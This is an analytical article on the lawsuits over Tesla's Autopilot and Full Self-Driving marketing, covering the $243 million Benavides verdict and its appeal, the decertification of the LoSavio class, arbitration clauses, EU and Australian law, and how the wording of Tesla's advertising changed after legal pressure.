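Tesla blamed McGee alone. It pointed out that he was speeding in the dark, had his foot on the accelerator and was not looking at the road. It said no car sold anywhere in 2019 would have stopped in those circumstances, and its tests of the most advanced models supported this. One of the plaintiffs' experts, Alan Moore, testified that he drove a Model S and considered it the best car he had ever had.

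The point about braking is strong, but it addresses only one of the alleged defects. The plaintiffs also said that Tesla should not have let McGee use Autopilot on that road, and GM had shown that a company could impose such a limit. Tesla replied that no car on sale had all the features the experts wanted, but a jury could reasonably think that one of those features would have been enough.

Tesla argued more convincingly that the experts could not prove what McGee would have done in a different car. Both conceded that he might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot. Cummings also admitted that she had no scientific study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused users, although a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany had found that 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself.

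### How a third of the blame became $243 million

In August 2025 the jury found that a defect in the car and McGee's negligence were both legal causes of the victims' injuries, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. The jury assigned McGee 67% of the fault and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, including $70 million for Angulo.

In Florida, each wrongdoer generally pays only its own share of such losses. Tesla's 33% came to about $42.6 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum, and Tesla did not have to cover the rest of his share. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which were not reduced to match its share of the fault, bringing the total to about $243 million. Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Electrek (2026).

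The jury thought McGee was twice as responsible as Tesla, but the award against Tesla still exceeded the victims' entire losses because it included punitive damages. These depend on how badly a company behaved, not on how much of the harm it caused, so a small share of fault doesn't rule them out. However, Florida allows them against a carmaker only for a disregard of human life comparable to manslaughter.

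Florida also generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. Tesla argues that this means three times the $42.6 million it owes. If the cap were instead based on the full $129 million, it would be $387 million, well above the punitive award. Tesla also argues that the Constitution limits the punitive damages here to the amount of compensation it owes. The table shows what Tesla would owe under each view if the compensation stayed the same.

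| Outcome on punitive damages | Punitive damages | Total for Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| The award stands | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Three times Tesla's share of the compensation | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share of the compensation | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| None | $0 | $42.6 million |

Only the last of these would leave Tesla paying less than the $60 million settlement it refused, though Tesla has also asked for a cut in the compensation itself and a new trial.

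Bloom upheld the whole award in a ruling that became public on 20 February 2026. According to Insurance Journal (2026), she wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

On 9 July 2026, several outsiders filed briefs supporting Tesla. The attorneys general of those three states asked the court to throw out the judgment, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) emphasised McGee's 67% share of the fault and argued that Tesla did nothing reprehensible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objected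 that the verdict would make automakers adopt features that were not standard. NetChoice, a technology trade group that joined the Chamber's brief, said the award rests on current industry standards instead of those of 2019.

That last objection would be a good one if the plaintiffs had relied on later technology, because under Florida law juries must consider what was possible when the manufacturer built the car. But the plaintiffs mainly compared Tesla's system with GM's, which was on sale before McGee bought his Tesla. The appeal still appeared undecided in early December 2026.

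### Cases that Tesla won

Tesla won two jury trials over Autopilot crashes in California in 2023. In the first, Justine Hsu sued after her Model S swerved into a kerb on a Los Angeles street and the airbag injured her face. In April the jury awarded her nothing. Tesla's manual told drivers not to use Autopilot on city streets, and jurors said afterwards that the company had made it clear that the car was not self-driving.

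The second trial concerned Micah Lee, who died in 2019 when his Model 3 left a highway east of Los Angeles at 65 mph and hit a tree. Two passengers were badly hurt. They and Lee's estate blamed a fault in Autopilot's steering, while Tesla said that Lee had been drinking and that it was unclear whether Autopilot was on. In October 2023, the jury voted 9–3 that the car had no manufacturing defect. The verdict came on the fourth day of deliberations, although Marquette Law School writes that the jury had "no trouble" reaching it.

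Neither verdict establishes that warnings defeat claims based on advertising. Lee's jury mainly decided whether something was wrong with the car. Hsu was the driver, so jurors could ask why she had not followed the instructions. Benavides and Angulo were third parties with no instructions to follow. According to the Marquette post, theirs was the first of these trials with a third party as the victim, though Lee's passengers had not been driving either. A jury will probably excuse an automaker more readily when the person suing is the one who ignored the warnings.

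Three trials are also a small and unusual sample. Fortune (2025) reported that judges often dismiss suits over Tesla crashes and that Tesla often settles others. Tesla settled the Huang case just before trial, and Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reported another settlement in September 2026.

Jeremy Banner died in March 2019 when his Model 3, with Autopilot on, ran under the trailer of a lorry crossing the road. In 2023 a Florida trial judge, Reid Scott, let his family seek punitive damages from Tesla. Drive Tesla Canada's *Judge Suggests Tesla and Elon Musk Were Aware of Autopilot’s Shortcomings* reports that Scott found reasonable evidence that Musk and other executives knew of Autopilot's weaknesses, and that he pointed to a marketing strategy that portrayed Tesla's products as autonomous.

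In February 2025 a state appeals court reversed that decision in *Tesla v. Banner*. The court described Autopilot as "state-of-the-art" and found that it complied with all industry and regulatory standards. It held that under Florida law a jury could not punish Tesla for leaving out technology "that it did not advertise and that did not exist". This reasoning would have helped Tesla less if it had clearly advertised that its cars would brake for crossing lorries.

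Bloom declined to follow *Banner*. She noted that the family in that case had not yet gathered a full record, while the *Benavides* plaintiffs had evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have avoided it, as other manufacturers had. Tesla replies that a federal court applying Florida law must reach the same result as Florida's courts would on materially identical facts.

This may be Tesla's best argument against the punitive damages. The two crashes happened in the same state, in March and April 2019, with the same driver-assistance system, and Tesla can hardly have become much more culpable in between. The cases differ in what the lawyers had managed to prove, and the Eleventh Circuit will have to decide whether that difference is enough to support the punitive damages.

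A newer case may test how far the driver's actions protect Tesla. In 2026 a Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026) reports that her family sued both Tesla and the driver over the design of the driver assistance. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. McGee never pressed his accelerator by more than 20%, and Autopilot kept steering. It is much harder to argue that a driver who floors the accelerator was trusting the software to drive.

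### Can a promise about the future cause a crash today?

Read literally, a promise that a car will drive itself next year is a warning that it cannot do so now. A driver who understands the promise has no reason to look away from the road. McGee's car makes the point sharply, because both sides accepted that his package lacked the hardware to become self-driving later. (It is hard to see how that fits with the Hardware Statement, which Tesla was making about all its new cars at the time.)

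A forecast can still affect how people drive. If a company says it expects to stop monitoring drivers within months, people may infer that the present system hardly needs a driver. Software updates add to the confusion because owners may not know which of the promised abilities an update has added.

People can also take a forecast as a claim about the present once its date arrives, if nobody has corrected it. McGee crashed in April 2019, just as Musk's two-year forecast about sleeping in a moving Tesla came due. Someone who remembered the forecast and had heard nothing since might have assumed the technology was ready or nearly ready. There is no evidence that McGee had heard the forecast, but the example suggests that automakers should withdraw expired dates as publicly as they announced them.

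The best evidence that a forecast influenced a particular driver would come from before the crash. The driver's messages or viewing history might show what they had seen, and data from the car might show whether they began to ignore alerts soon afterwards. Testimony after a crash is less reliable, because a driver who blames the advertising may hope that the automaker will pay part of the damages. McGee, however, said that Musk's statements had not affected his decision to buy the car. A statement can still affect how someone drives even if it didn't affect that decision, and McGee also said that he had probably watched online videos of people using the car without their hands.

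General evidence that advertising increases risk may not be enough to prove that it caused a particular crash. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers who wrongly think their car will brake for parked vehicles hit them 15 times per billion miles, and drivers who know better hit them 10 times. The false belief raises the crash rate by half, but two-thirds of the first group's crashes would have happened anyway. A court could not conclude from these figures alone that the belief probably caused any particular crash. The first group's rate would have to be above 20 to support that conclusion.

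Design claims avoid much of this difficulty. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* had to prove that a defect contributed to the crash, and could use the advertising to explain why the design was defective. Critics may reasonably object that this lets a jury punish a company for forecasts that influenced nobody involved. The advertising is supposed to show only what consumers expected, but jurors may find it hard not to punish the company for the forecasts as well.

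### Changes made after a crash

An automaker may worry that a jury will treat a correction to its advertising as an admission of fault. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence is meant to remove that worry. If a company takes a step that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the injured person generally cannot use that step to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning, but can use it for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or proving that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes that.

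In *Benavides*, the parties argued over Tesla's December 2023 recall, a software update that gave drivers more frequent alerts. Bloom ruled that the plaintiffs could use the recall to show that such an update had been feasible, but not to show that Tesla was at fault. She called the point largely moot because Tesla did not dispute that it could have made the change. Conceding feasibility is a sensible tactic for a company in Tesla's position, since it gives plaintiffs less reason to mention the recall.

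The rule should cover a change of name too. Someone whom a Tesla injured in 2021 could not normally use the addition of "(Supervised)" in 2024 to prove that the old name was inadequate. But the protection has gaps:

- The rule covers only steps that a company takes after the injury. If someone bought a car in 2019 and crashed it in 2025, the new name of 2024 came first, and the jury could hear about it.
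- Some courts do not apply the rule to changes that a government forced on the company. A plaintiff could argue that this describes Tesla's decision to drop "Autopilot" in California under threat of suspension.
- State courts have their own rules. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that the state's version did not apply to strict product liability, which doesn't depend on fault.

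Even with these gaps, a company usually gains by correcting a misleading name. The correction protects it in later cases, and delay gives future plaintiffs better evidence that it knew of the problem and did nothing. Bloom said that the plaintiffs could use such a failure to act in seeking punitive damages.

### Presentation under the EU's new directive

In the European Union, Directive 2024/2853 on liability for defective products applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's "presentation". The 1985 directive, which the new one replaces, also mentioned presentation, which lawyers generally take to include advertising. The new text adds labels and instructions as examples. Under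 it, courts must also consider a product's ability to acquire new features after sale.

This resembles the consumer-expectation test. The standard is what the public at large may expect, so an injured pedestrian would not have to show that the driver had seen a particular advertisement. According to the directive's recitals, which guide its interpretation, foreseeable use can include mistakes people make through lack of concentration, and a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Tesla would therefore struggle to win with the main arguments it made in Florida.

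A manufacturer could also have to pay a larger share of the damages. Under Article 13 of the directive, it cannot reduce what it owes a victim because a third party contributed to the harm, although it can try to recover money from the third party afterwards. If the Key Largo crash had happened under these rules and a court had found the car defective, Tesla would have owed Benavides's family and Angulo full compensation, even though McGee was 67% at fault. But the directive does not provide for punitive damages, and European courts usually award far less than $129 million for such injuries.

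The directive covers death, injury and damage to property or data, so it doesn't help an owner whose only complaint is that the promised software never came. A car sold before the deadline normally stays under the old rules, but the directive can treat a substantially modified product as a new one, and the modification can be a software update. If the promised software later turned driver assistance into automated driving, that update might be substantial enough to bring an old car under the new law.

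## Who can sue together, and what a broken promise costs

A Tesla owner who never crashed but paid for self-driving capability that never arrived has typically lost between $3,000 and $15,000, depending on when they paid. A lawyer charging $400 an hour would use up an $8,000 claim in 20 hours, so refund claims mostly depend on whether a judge lets one buyer sue on behalf of many.

That permission is called class certification. When the members want money, Rule 23 of the federal court rules requires that the questions they share "predominate" over those that differ between members. Buyers share the question of whether Tesla's cameras are good enough for full self-driving, but whether they ever read Tesla's claim about the cameras varies from buyer to buyer, and LoSavio's class eventually failed on that question.

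### The arbitration clause

Most people who paid for Full Self-Driving in California could not have joined LoSavio's class because Tesla's purchase contracts have included an arbitration clause since about May 2017. The clause sends each customer's dispute to a private arbitrator individually. States have little power to block such clauses. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court stopped California from striking them down merely because they rule out class actions.

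Five owners, including LoSavio, brought the original lawsuits. Tesla responded with its *Notice of Motion and Motion to Compel and Stay Pending Arbitration* (2022), and in 2023 the court sent one group of the owners to individual arbitration. The ruling spared Tesla from class claims on behalf of much larger groups of owners, according to Reuters' *Tesla scores Autopilot victory as judge rules owners must use arbitration* (2023). LoSavio could stay in court because he had bought his car in early 2017.

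Buyers can opt out of the clause. A 2020 contract that Migliaccio & Rathod quote in their complaint gave the customer 30 days to mail a letter to a P.O. box in Fremont with their name, the car's identification number and a statement that they were opting out. The letter costs little to send, but few buyers find the clause and consider, in their first month with the car, that they might want to sue its maker.

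### Judge Lin's classes

In *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California certified two classes of people who had paid separately for Full Self-Driving and either got the car in California or now lived there. One covered payments from 20 October 2016 to 19 May 2017, before the arbitration clause. The other covered payments from then until 31 July 2024, but only by buyers who had opted out of arbitration. A third class, which could seek a court order about Tesla's advertising, consisted of members of the first two who said they would like to buy the package in future but couldn't trust what Tesla said about it.

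The class periods are based on when the Hardware Statement was online. The first starts on the day Tesla's Autopilot page went up, according to an internet archive, and the second ends just before Tesla removed the statement. Lin excluded people who bought only Enhanced Autopilot because LoSavio's expert hadn't explained why a claim about full self-driving would matter to them. The public version of the order redacts the size of each class, and *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* asked why.

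Courts usually infer that a whole class saw a claim if it was on the product's label or if the company advertised it so heavily that almost nobody could have missed it. Tesla had no label and bought no television commercials, but Lin thought this helped LoSavio. She reasoned that Tesla has no independent dealers and that its Autopilot page was the main source of detailed information about the package, and typically the only written one, so someone about to spend thousands of dollars would almost certainly read it. She compared the page to packaging, which courts generally assume shoppers have seen, even though some ignore it.

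The same words on another automaker's website might not have been enough. Lin distinguished two earlier cases from this one. In a case about Ford's touchscreens, the owners had not shown how long the claims were on Ford's site or that buyers relied on the site for information. In a Honda case, brochures and months of television commercials had reached too few of the buyers. A company that sells through dealers can also argue that its customers heard many different sales pitches.

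Tesla's best evidence against the inference was a table of web traffic. In December 2019, more than 11 million people visited its website, but only about 14,000 visited the Autopilot page and 1,000 the 2016 blog post. Lin answered that most visitors to the site weren't buying Full Self-Driving, so little could be learned from the figures about those who were. The table also left out anyone using an ad blocker and the Model S and Model X pages, which had carried the statement at times. She was right that the relevant figure is the share of buyers who saw the statement, but nobody had measured it, and LoSavio's expert had not yet done a survey.

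The Cross-Country Statement did much worse, because buyers could have encountered it only through Musk's remark to reporters, his three Twitter posts or news coverage of them. His 2017 post drew about 300 responses and his 2019 post about 2,300, and LoSavio had no figures for the 2016 post. Lin noted Musk's 200 million followers, but without evidence of how many people had actually seen the posts, she would not assume that almost every buyer had.

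Lin found that the other main issues could be decided for everyone at once. Tesla pointed out that its cars had different computers and cameras, but LoSavio's engineering expert said they all struggled in bad weather. Tesla also said that many buyers had sued too late. Lin thought this was largely a shared question too, because Tesla's website had told everyone that self-driving awaited software validation and regulatory approval. A jury could decide whether that misled buyers into blaming regulators for the delay.

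### Why the Ninth Circuit undid the classes

A company normally can't appeal until there is a final judgment, but federal appeals courts can review class certification early. The Ninth Circuit agreed to do so, and Lin paused the case on 5 January 2026, as Mealey's reported in *Tesla ‘Self-Driving’ Cars Suit Paused For 9th Circuit Interlocutory Appeal* (2026).

Tesla argued there was no proof that every class member had viewed the statement on its webpage, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*.

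The U.S. Chamber of Commerce developed the point in a supporting brief. It argued that people who never saw an advertisement cannot have bought anything because of it, so they have no injury and, under the Constitution, no right to sue in federal court. Lin had accepted that customers could order the package without opening the Autopilot page. The Chamber added that they could also buy it at a Tesla sales centre after talking to an employee, perhaps because they wanted the features it already had. It argued that courts should infer exposure only when buyers could not have avoided the statement. Otherwise, it said, a class would include uninjured people, and the court could remove them only by asking each member what they had read.

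LoSavio's lawyers replied on 13 April that the evidence supported "an inference of class exposure", according to Mealey's *Tesla Driver Defends Class Certification Based On Unfair ‘Self-Driving’ Claims* (2026). They called Tesla's misleading advertising "pervasive", according to Chiem's *Tesla Drivers Urge 9th Circ. To Preserve False Ad Class* (2026). That description is fair, since the advertising was on the company's own website for eight years, but many customers could still have missed it. If 80% of a class of 3,000 had seen it, the other 600 members would have no case, and Tesla's sales records would not necessarily identify them.

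On 16 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit vacated the class certification. Claims Journal reported that the panel (Judges Ronald Gould, Jay Bybee and Daniel Bress) found too many individual questions about what buyers saw before paying. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* likewise reports that there was no proof all members saw the same statement about the hardware. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's summary (2026), shared questions therefore did not predominate.

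The ruling is procedural. No court has yet determined whether the Hardware Statement was false, whether it would have misled a reasonable buyer, or whether Tesla owes anyone in the case a refund. LoSavio can still pursue his own claim.

His lawyers said the judges "did not fully appreciate the unique circumstances here". The lawyers have asked the full Ninth Circuit to clarify the standard for classes in deceptive-advertising cases, Law360 reported. A majority of the court's active judges would have to vote for a rehearing, which they rarely do. The request still appeared to be pending in early December 2026.

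Other members of the former classes may not be able to wait for an answer. A pending class action generally pauses the time its members have to bring their own suits, but that time can start running again once a court rejects the class. The rules are less certain for state-law claims such as these.

### What is easiest to challenge together

The two rulings favor companies that scatter their claims. Lin would have allowed a class action over statements that stayed on a product page for years, but not over Musk's posts, even though only the posts gave dates. The Ninth Circuit was stricter and rejected a class action over the page too. An automaker that keeps bold forecasts off its website and leaves them to its chief executive's interviews and social media would be hard for buyers to sue as a group, even if millions of people heard some version of the message.

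A lawyer advising an automaker today would notice the difference, but there is no evidence that Tesla arranged its marketing with it in mind. Musk was making such claims long before LoSavio sued, and the Hardware Statement stayed on the website until 2024.

A uniform label doesn't guarantee class certification either. Gibson Dunn's *Class Actions 2025 Fourth Quarter Update* discusses a ruling against a class of Folgers coffee buyers and concludes that buyers may fail the predominance requirement even when every package carries the same statement, because they can interpret it differently or ignore it. (The firm represented the coffee's maker.) But a divided Ninth Circuit panel upheld a class against Bayer in April 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Drake v. Bayer Healthcare LLC* (2026), although the Chamber had argued that many class members might be uninjured.

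Every buyer of Tesla's package saw the name "Full Self-Driving Capability" when ordering it, so a suit about the name would largely avoid the problem of proving that each buyer saw the claim. Buyers could also point to the administrative judge's finding in the California DMV case that the name was false. Tesla would answer that its warning appeared on the order page too. The parties would then be back to disputing whether a disclaimer can cure a misleading name, but a court could answer that question once for all buyers.

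Shareholders have it easier on this point. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court let investors presume that a public falsehood affected the share price, and therefore everyone who bought at that price, even those who hadn't heard it. One could argue similarly that Musk's promises raised what Tesla could charge for Full Self-Driving, so that even a buyer who had never heard of him overpaid. But California's Supreme Court refused to extend the presumption to ordinary fraud claims in *Mirkin v. Wasserman* (1993). It is a little perverse that buyers can't sue together when they can allege falsity more easily than investors, who can sue together over Musk's forecasts but struggle to show that they were false.

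### The June 2026 complaint

David Waller, the Kentucky owner who paid $7,000 for Full Self-Driving in 2020, filed his suit in the same federal district in June 2026, four months before the Ninth Circuit's ruling. Migliaccio & Rathod describe a nationwide class of people who bought Teslas with Hardware 3 or earlier equipment, and a smaller class for Kentucky. They estimate the suit covers hundreds of thousands of people.

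The arbitration clause doesn't bind Waller, because he opted out a week after he bought the car. Most of his proposed class probably didn't opt out, so unless he can defeat the clause, the class could shrink from hundreds of thousands of members to a few thousand. A nationwide class would also have to deal with differences among the 50 states' consumer laws.

Waller's complaint is unusually precise about what he saw, listing 14 articles from spring 2020, 13 of them on the website Electrek, about subjects such as traffic lights, self-parking and Musk's plan for robotaxis by the end of that year. The list is good evidence that he relied on Tesla's promises, but it makes him a doubtful representative for other buyers, because hardly any of them will have read the same 14 articles. The first item on his list, the page where he bought the car and was offered "Full Self-Driving Capability" for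 an extra charge, is more useful for a class.

Musk's admissions about Hardware 3 give Waller a stronger case that the statement was false for everyone than LoSavio had when he first sued. After October's ruling, however, proving this is not enough to certify a class.

### The Australian class action

Australian owners don't face the same obstacle. In February 2025 the law firm JGA Saddler filed a class action against Tesla in the Federal Court of Australia. A litigation funder, Woodsford, is paying the costs in return for a share of any winnings. The suit combines three complaints about the Model 3 and Model Y: sudden braking for no reason, shorter range than advertised, and hardware that cannot deliver full self-driving.

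A group action in the Federal Court needs at least seven people whose claims arise from similar circumstances and share one substantial question. The court doesn't certify classes, and the shared questions don't have to predominate. Tesla can ask the judge to stop the case from continuing as a group action, but it has to make that argument itself. Individual questions, such as what each owner read, can wait until the court has answered the shared ones, but an owner may still have to prove a loss.

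Australian consumer law is also much stricter about forecasts. A claim about the future is misleading if the company had no reasonable grounds for it, and the law presumes that it had none unless it produces some evidence of them. Tesla would therefore have to show why it thought its promise was reasonable, whereas the buyers in LoSavio's case have to find evidence of the engineers' doubts in Tesla's files. People who want forecasts protected might accept the Australian rule because an honest company should have such evidence, though a company that sincerely believed its forecast but had no evidence for it would lose.

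In Australia, the losing side usually pays much of the winner's legal costs, which deters lawsuits. A litigation funder will therefore back only a case with a good chance of winning and a large enough class.

### One owner at a time

Individual claims can succeed. Marc Dobin, a lawyer in Washington State, paid $10,000 for Full Self-Driving in 2021 and took Tesla to arbitration after the promised city-street driving didn't arrive on time. In 2025 the arbitrator ordered Tesla to refund the money with tax and to cover nearly $8,000 in arbitration costs. In Britain, Tesla owner Edward Butler brought a small-claims case over Full Self-Driving, and Tesla settled it for about £8,000 in 2023.

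Those two cases are poor evidence of how most claims would end, because arbitration is usually private and winners tend to publicise their results, while owners who lose or give up rarely make the news. Dobin also had the advantage of being a lawyer.

Small-claims court is probably the cheapest route for a Californian. An individual can claim up to $12,500, enough to cover most versions of the package, and neither side normally brings a lawyer to the hearing. But the owner gets no access to Tesla's internal emails, and a win doesn't bind other judges. Small-claims court is therefore better suited to a simple argument, such as "I paid for this feature and never received it", than to proving what Musk knew in 2017.

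Arbitration can become expensive for a company if enough customers file at once, because consumer arbitration rules generally make the company pay most of the fees, whoever wins. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate individually with more than 5,000 couriers, which meant about $9.5 million in fees before any arbitrator had heard a case. If 3,000 Tesla owners each filed a claim that cost $8,000 to arbitrate, as Dobin's did, the fees alone would be $24 million, though someone would first have to find those owners and persuade each of them to file.

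### What each buyer could recover

LoSavio's lawyers wanted a full refund for each class member. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, they argued that Tesla had delivered nothing it could plausibly sell as safe, reliable self-driving, so what buyers received was worth nothing. Tesla disputes this, and Lin thought a jury could decide the question for the whole class. If the features were worth something, a court would normally subtract their value from the refund.

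It is hard to accept that the features buyers received were worth nothing in general. Many owners use the automatic lane changes and city-street steering, and some clearly like them. But an early buyer who sold the car in 2019 may have received almost nothing beyond what Enhanced Autopilot already offered. Awarding everyone in the class the same average amount would therefore give some people too much and others too little.

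The usual alternative is the price premium, the extra amount buyers paid because of the false claim. Economists often estimate it with a survey in which people choose between versions of a product at different prices, some with the disputed claim and some without. Suppose buyers would pay $8,000 for a package with the Hardware Statement and $5,000 for the same features described as driver assistance. The premium is $3,000, which each buyer gets back. The measure must also match the legal theory, so a survey that tested the name "Full Self-Driving" would not work in a case about the Hardware Statement.

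The size of a refund also depends on the original price. LoSavio paid $8,000, but $5,000 of that was for Enhanced Autopilot, which Lin had excluded as a basis for class membership, so his refund as a class member might have been only the $3,000 he paid for the Full Self-Driving package. Someone who subscribed for six months at $99 a month would get back at most $594.

### Refunds and suspension compared

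The threat to Tesla from a refund case depends mainly on how many buyers can join it. The court redacted the class sizes. Particle.news' *Tesla Faces Class-Action Backlash Over Long‑Promised Self‑Driving*, a summary of other outlets' reporting, puts the total at roughly 3,000 owners and reports that many early buyers paid about $8,000.

There is no public count of Californians who have paid for the package. Tesla's finance chief said in October 2025 that paying customers made up about 12% of the company's worldwide fleet. If the share was similar in California, and Tesla sold about 850,000 cars there during the class period, the total would be around 100,000 people. Both conditions are assumptions, and the true number could easily be half or double that.

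The other sanction is the 30-day sales suspension that the California DMV threatened to impose on Tesla in December 2025. Tesla was then registering about 15,000 new cars a month in the state, worth $675 million in revenue at an assumed average price of $45,000. Refunds reduce profit directly, so the fair comparison is with the profit on those cars, about $115 million at an assumed gross margin of 17%.

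| Sanction | Size | Higher estimate | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds to Lin's classes | 3,000 buyers | $24 million (full refund of $8,000) | $9 million (premium of $3,000) |
| Refunds to all California buyers | 100,000 buyers | $800 million (full refund of $8,000) | $300 million (premium of $3,000) |
| 30-day suspension | 15,000 cars | $115 million (every sale lost) | $57 million (half the sales only delayed) |

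By these figures, the arbitration clause had already removed about 97% of Tesla's exposure to refunds in California before the Ninth Circuit ruled. Refunding the remaining 3,000 buyers would have cost Tesla less than the suspension, even using the highest estimate for the refunds and the lowest for the suspension.

If the class included every buyer, refunds would instead cost Tesla several times as much as the suspension. The regulator had the stronger threat in this case largely because it didn't need customers to sue together. But buyers would have received none of the money the suspension cost Tesla, and Tesla avoided the suspension by changing its advertising.

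## Whether the threat of litigation changes what automakers say

Tesla stopped using the word "Autopilot" in its California marketing when the DMV threatened its right to sell cars there, a clear case of a legal threat changing what an automaker says. Most legal threats are less direct, and a change in wording isn't always an improvement.

An automaker threatened with litigation can make its claims more accurate, as supporters of enforcement hope, or make fewer claims, as people who want forecasts protected fear. It can also move the same claims to where they are harder to sue over, such as the chief executive's interviews. One change can have several of these effects. If a company deletes a false sentence from its website and its chief executive repeats it to shareholders the next day, the website is more accurate but the public is no better informed.

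### Tesla's changes since 2024

The table sets Tesla's main changes beside the legal events that came before them. Timing alone can't show that a legal event caused a change, so the last column gives another plausible reason.

| Date | What Tesla changed | Legal event beforehand | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Replaced "Beta" with "(Supervised)" in the name Full Self-Driving | The DMV's amended accusations, November 2023 | A free trial was bringing in many inexperienced users |
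| August 2024 | Removed the Hardware Statement from its website | Judge Lin let buyers sue over the statement, May 2024 | Doubts about Hardware 3 |
| January 2026 | Stopped offering Autopilot in the United States and Canada | The DMV's decision, December 2025 | Drivers who want automatic steering now have to subscribe |
| February 2026 | Stopped selling Full Self-Driving for a one-off price | The same decision, and Lin's class order of August 2025 | Steadier revenue, and Musk's pay targets |
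| October 2026 | Dropped the name "Full Self-Driving" in Europe | No lawsuit, but an objection from Germany's transport ministry | Tesla wanted approval across the EU |

The "(Supervised)" label is the best example of a more accurate claim. The California DMV presents it as a response to the accusations of November 2023, but the case was already 16 months old by then, and Tesla had kept the old name. In April 2024, Tesla was also giving owners of capable cars a free month of the software, according to *Tesla Full Self-Driving Comes Out Of Beta, But Must Be Supervised* (Stumpf, 2024). Tesla therefore also had a safety reason to remind new users that they must supervise the software.

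Tesla also dropped the word "Capability", which its lawyers later said had referred to the future, so the new name no longer includes a forecast. But Quartz reported that Tesla removed much of the cautionary language from its disclaimer at the same time. The clearer name probably still helped buyers more than the milder disclaimer hurt them, because far more people read the name.

It is harder to tell whether litigation prompted Tesla to remove the Hardware Statement. Tesla took it down about three months after Lin ruled that buyers could sue over it, and the removal stopped the number of possible class members from growing. But Tesla has not publicly explained the removal, and its engineers may have concluded that the statement was wrong. New customers no longer saw a doubtful claim, but existing owners learned nothing until Musk conceded the point on an earnings call five months later.

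In January 2026 Tesla went further than the DMV required. The agency had objected to a word in Tesla's California advertising, and the company could have kept the product under a plainer name. Instead, as Carscoops noted, it discontinued the feature across the United States and Canada. The legal threat explains why Tesla dropped the name, but a wish to sell subscriptions better explains why it also dropped the feature.

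Tesla kept some of the old terms. In a February 2026 support guide to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), it still told owners to look under a menu called "Autopilot" and tap a button labelled "Start Self-Driving". Tesla could argue that the DMV's case, which concerned marketing, doesn't cover instructions for using a car, though drivers who see the button every day may not notice the distinction.

Tesla ended one-off sales of the software around the DMV's February deadline, although the DMV had not asked it to. Electrek pointed out that the change also distanced Tesla from its old promise that buyers would eventually get unsupervised driving. A subscriber pays each month for what the software does that month, which leaves much less to refund if a forecast fails. But Tesla also had a commercial reason for the change, because the pay package its shareholders approved for Musk in November 2025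 includes a target of ten million active subscriptions.

### Musk's forecasts in 2026

None of this made Musk noticeably more cautious about dates. At Davos in January 2026, he predicted that regulators in Europe and China would approve Full Self-Driving the following month, according to the Chinese news report *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026). Dutch regulators approved a restricted version in April, and other European countries followed. China had still not approved it in early December, when Musk hoped for approval by the end of the month.

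In April he said that unsupervised driving would reach customers' cars in the fourth quarter of 2026 at the earliest, as PCWPlus' *Musk önvezető álma még mindig nagyon messze van* reported. On an earnings call on 21 October, Tesla pushed the date back by about six months, to the second quarter of 2027.

The October forecast was nevertheless better than most earlier ones, because buyers could learn from it both when the feature might come and how limited it would be. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said that owners would first be able to add their cars to Tesla's managed robotaxi fleet. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, took this to mean that a customer's car would drive unsupervised only where Tesla's robotaxis already operate. At the time, they operated in parts of six American metropolitan areas, mostly on slower roads.

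Six weeks later, at the shareholder meeting of 3 December, Musk said he was 99% confident that Tesla's unsupervised systems would work "everywhere on Earth next year". Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*, describes this as a personal forecast, separate from company guidance. Musk's forecast is hard to reconcile with Elluswamy's unless Tesla can expand from a few American districts to the whole world within about a year. At the same meeting, Musk was much more cautious about letting owners run their own robotaxis, saying it would be dangerous to give everyone the ability to recover a stuck car remotely.

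Legal pressure appears to have changed what Tesla wrote but had little effect on what its chief executive, Elon Musk, said. Musk was already forecasting self-driving capability in speeches in 2016, so the removal of forecasts from Tesla's website doesn't explain why he made them there. This pattern reduces Tesla's legal risk to some extent, because buyers find it hard to bring a class action over scattered remarks.

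Tesla has also gone quiet about free upgrades for cars with Hardware 3. Before the October call, shareholders voted on questions for management. The fifth most popular, measured by shares, was when owners of these cars would learn whether they could get one. According to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, the company read out nine questions, including some that ranked lower, but skipped this one without comment.

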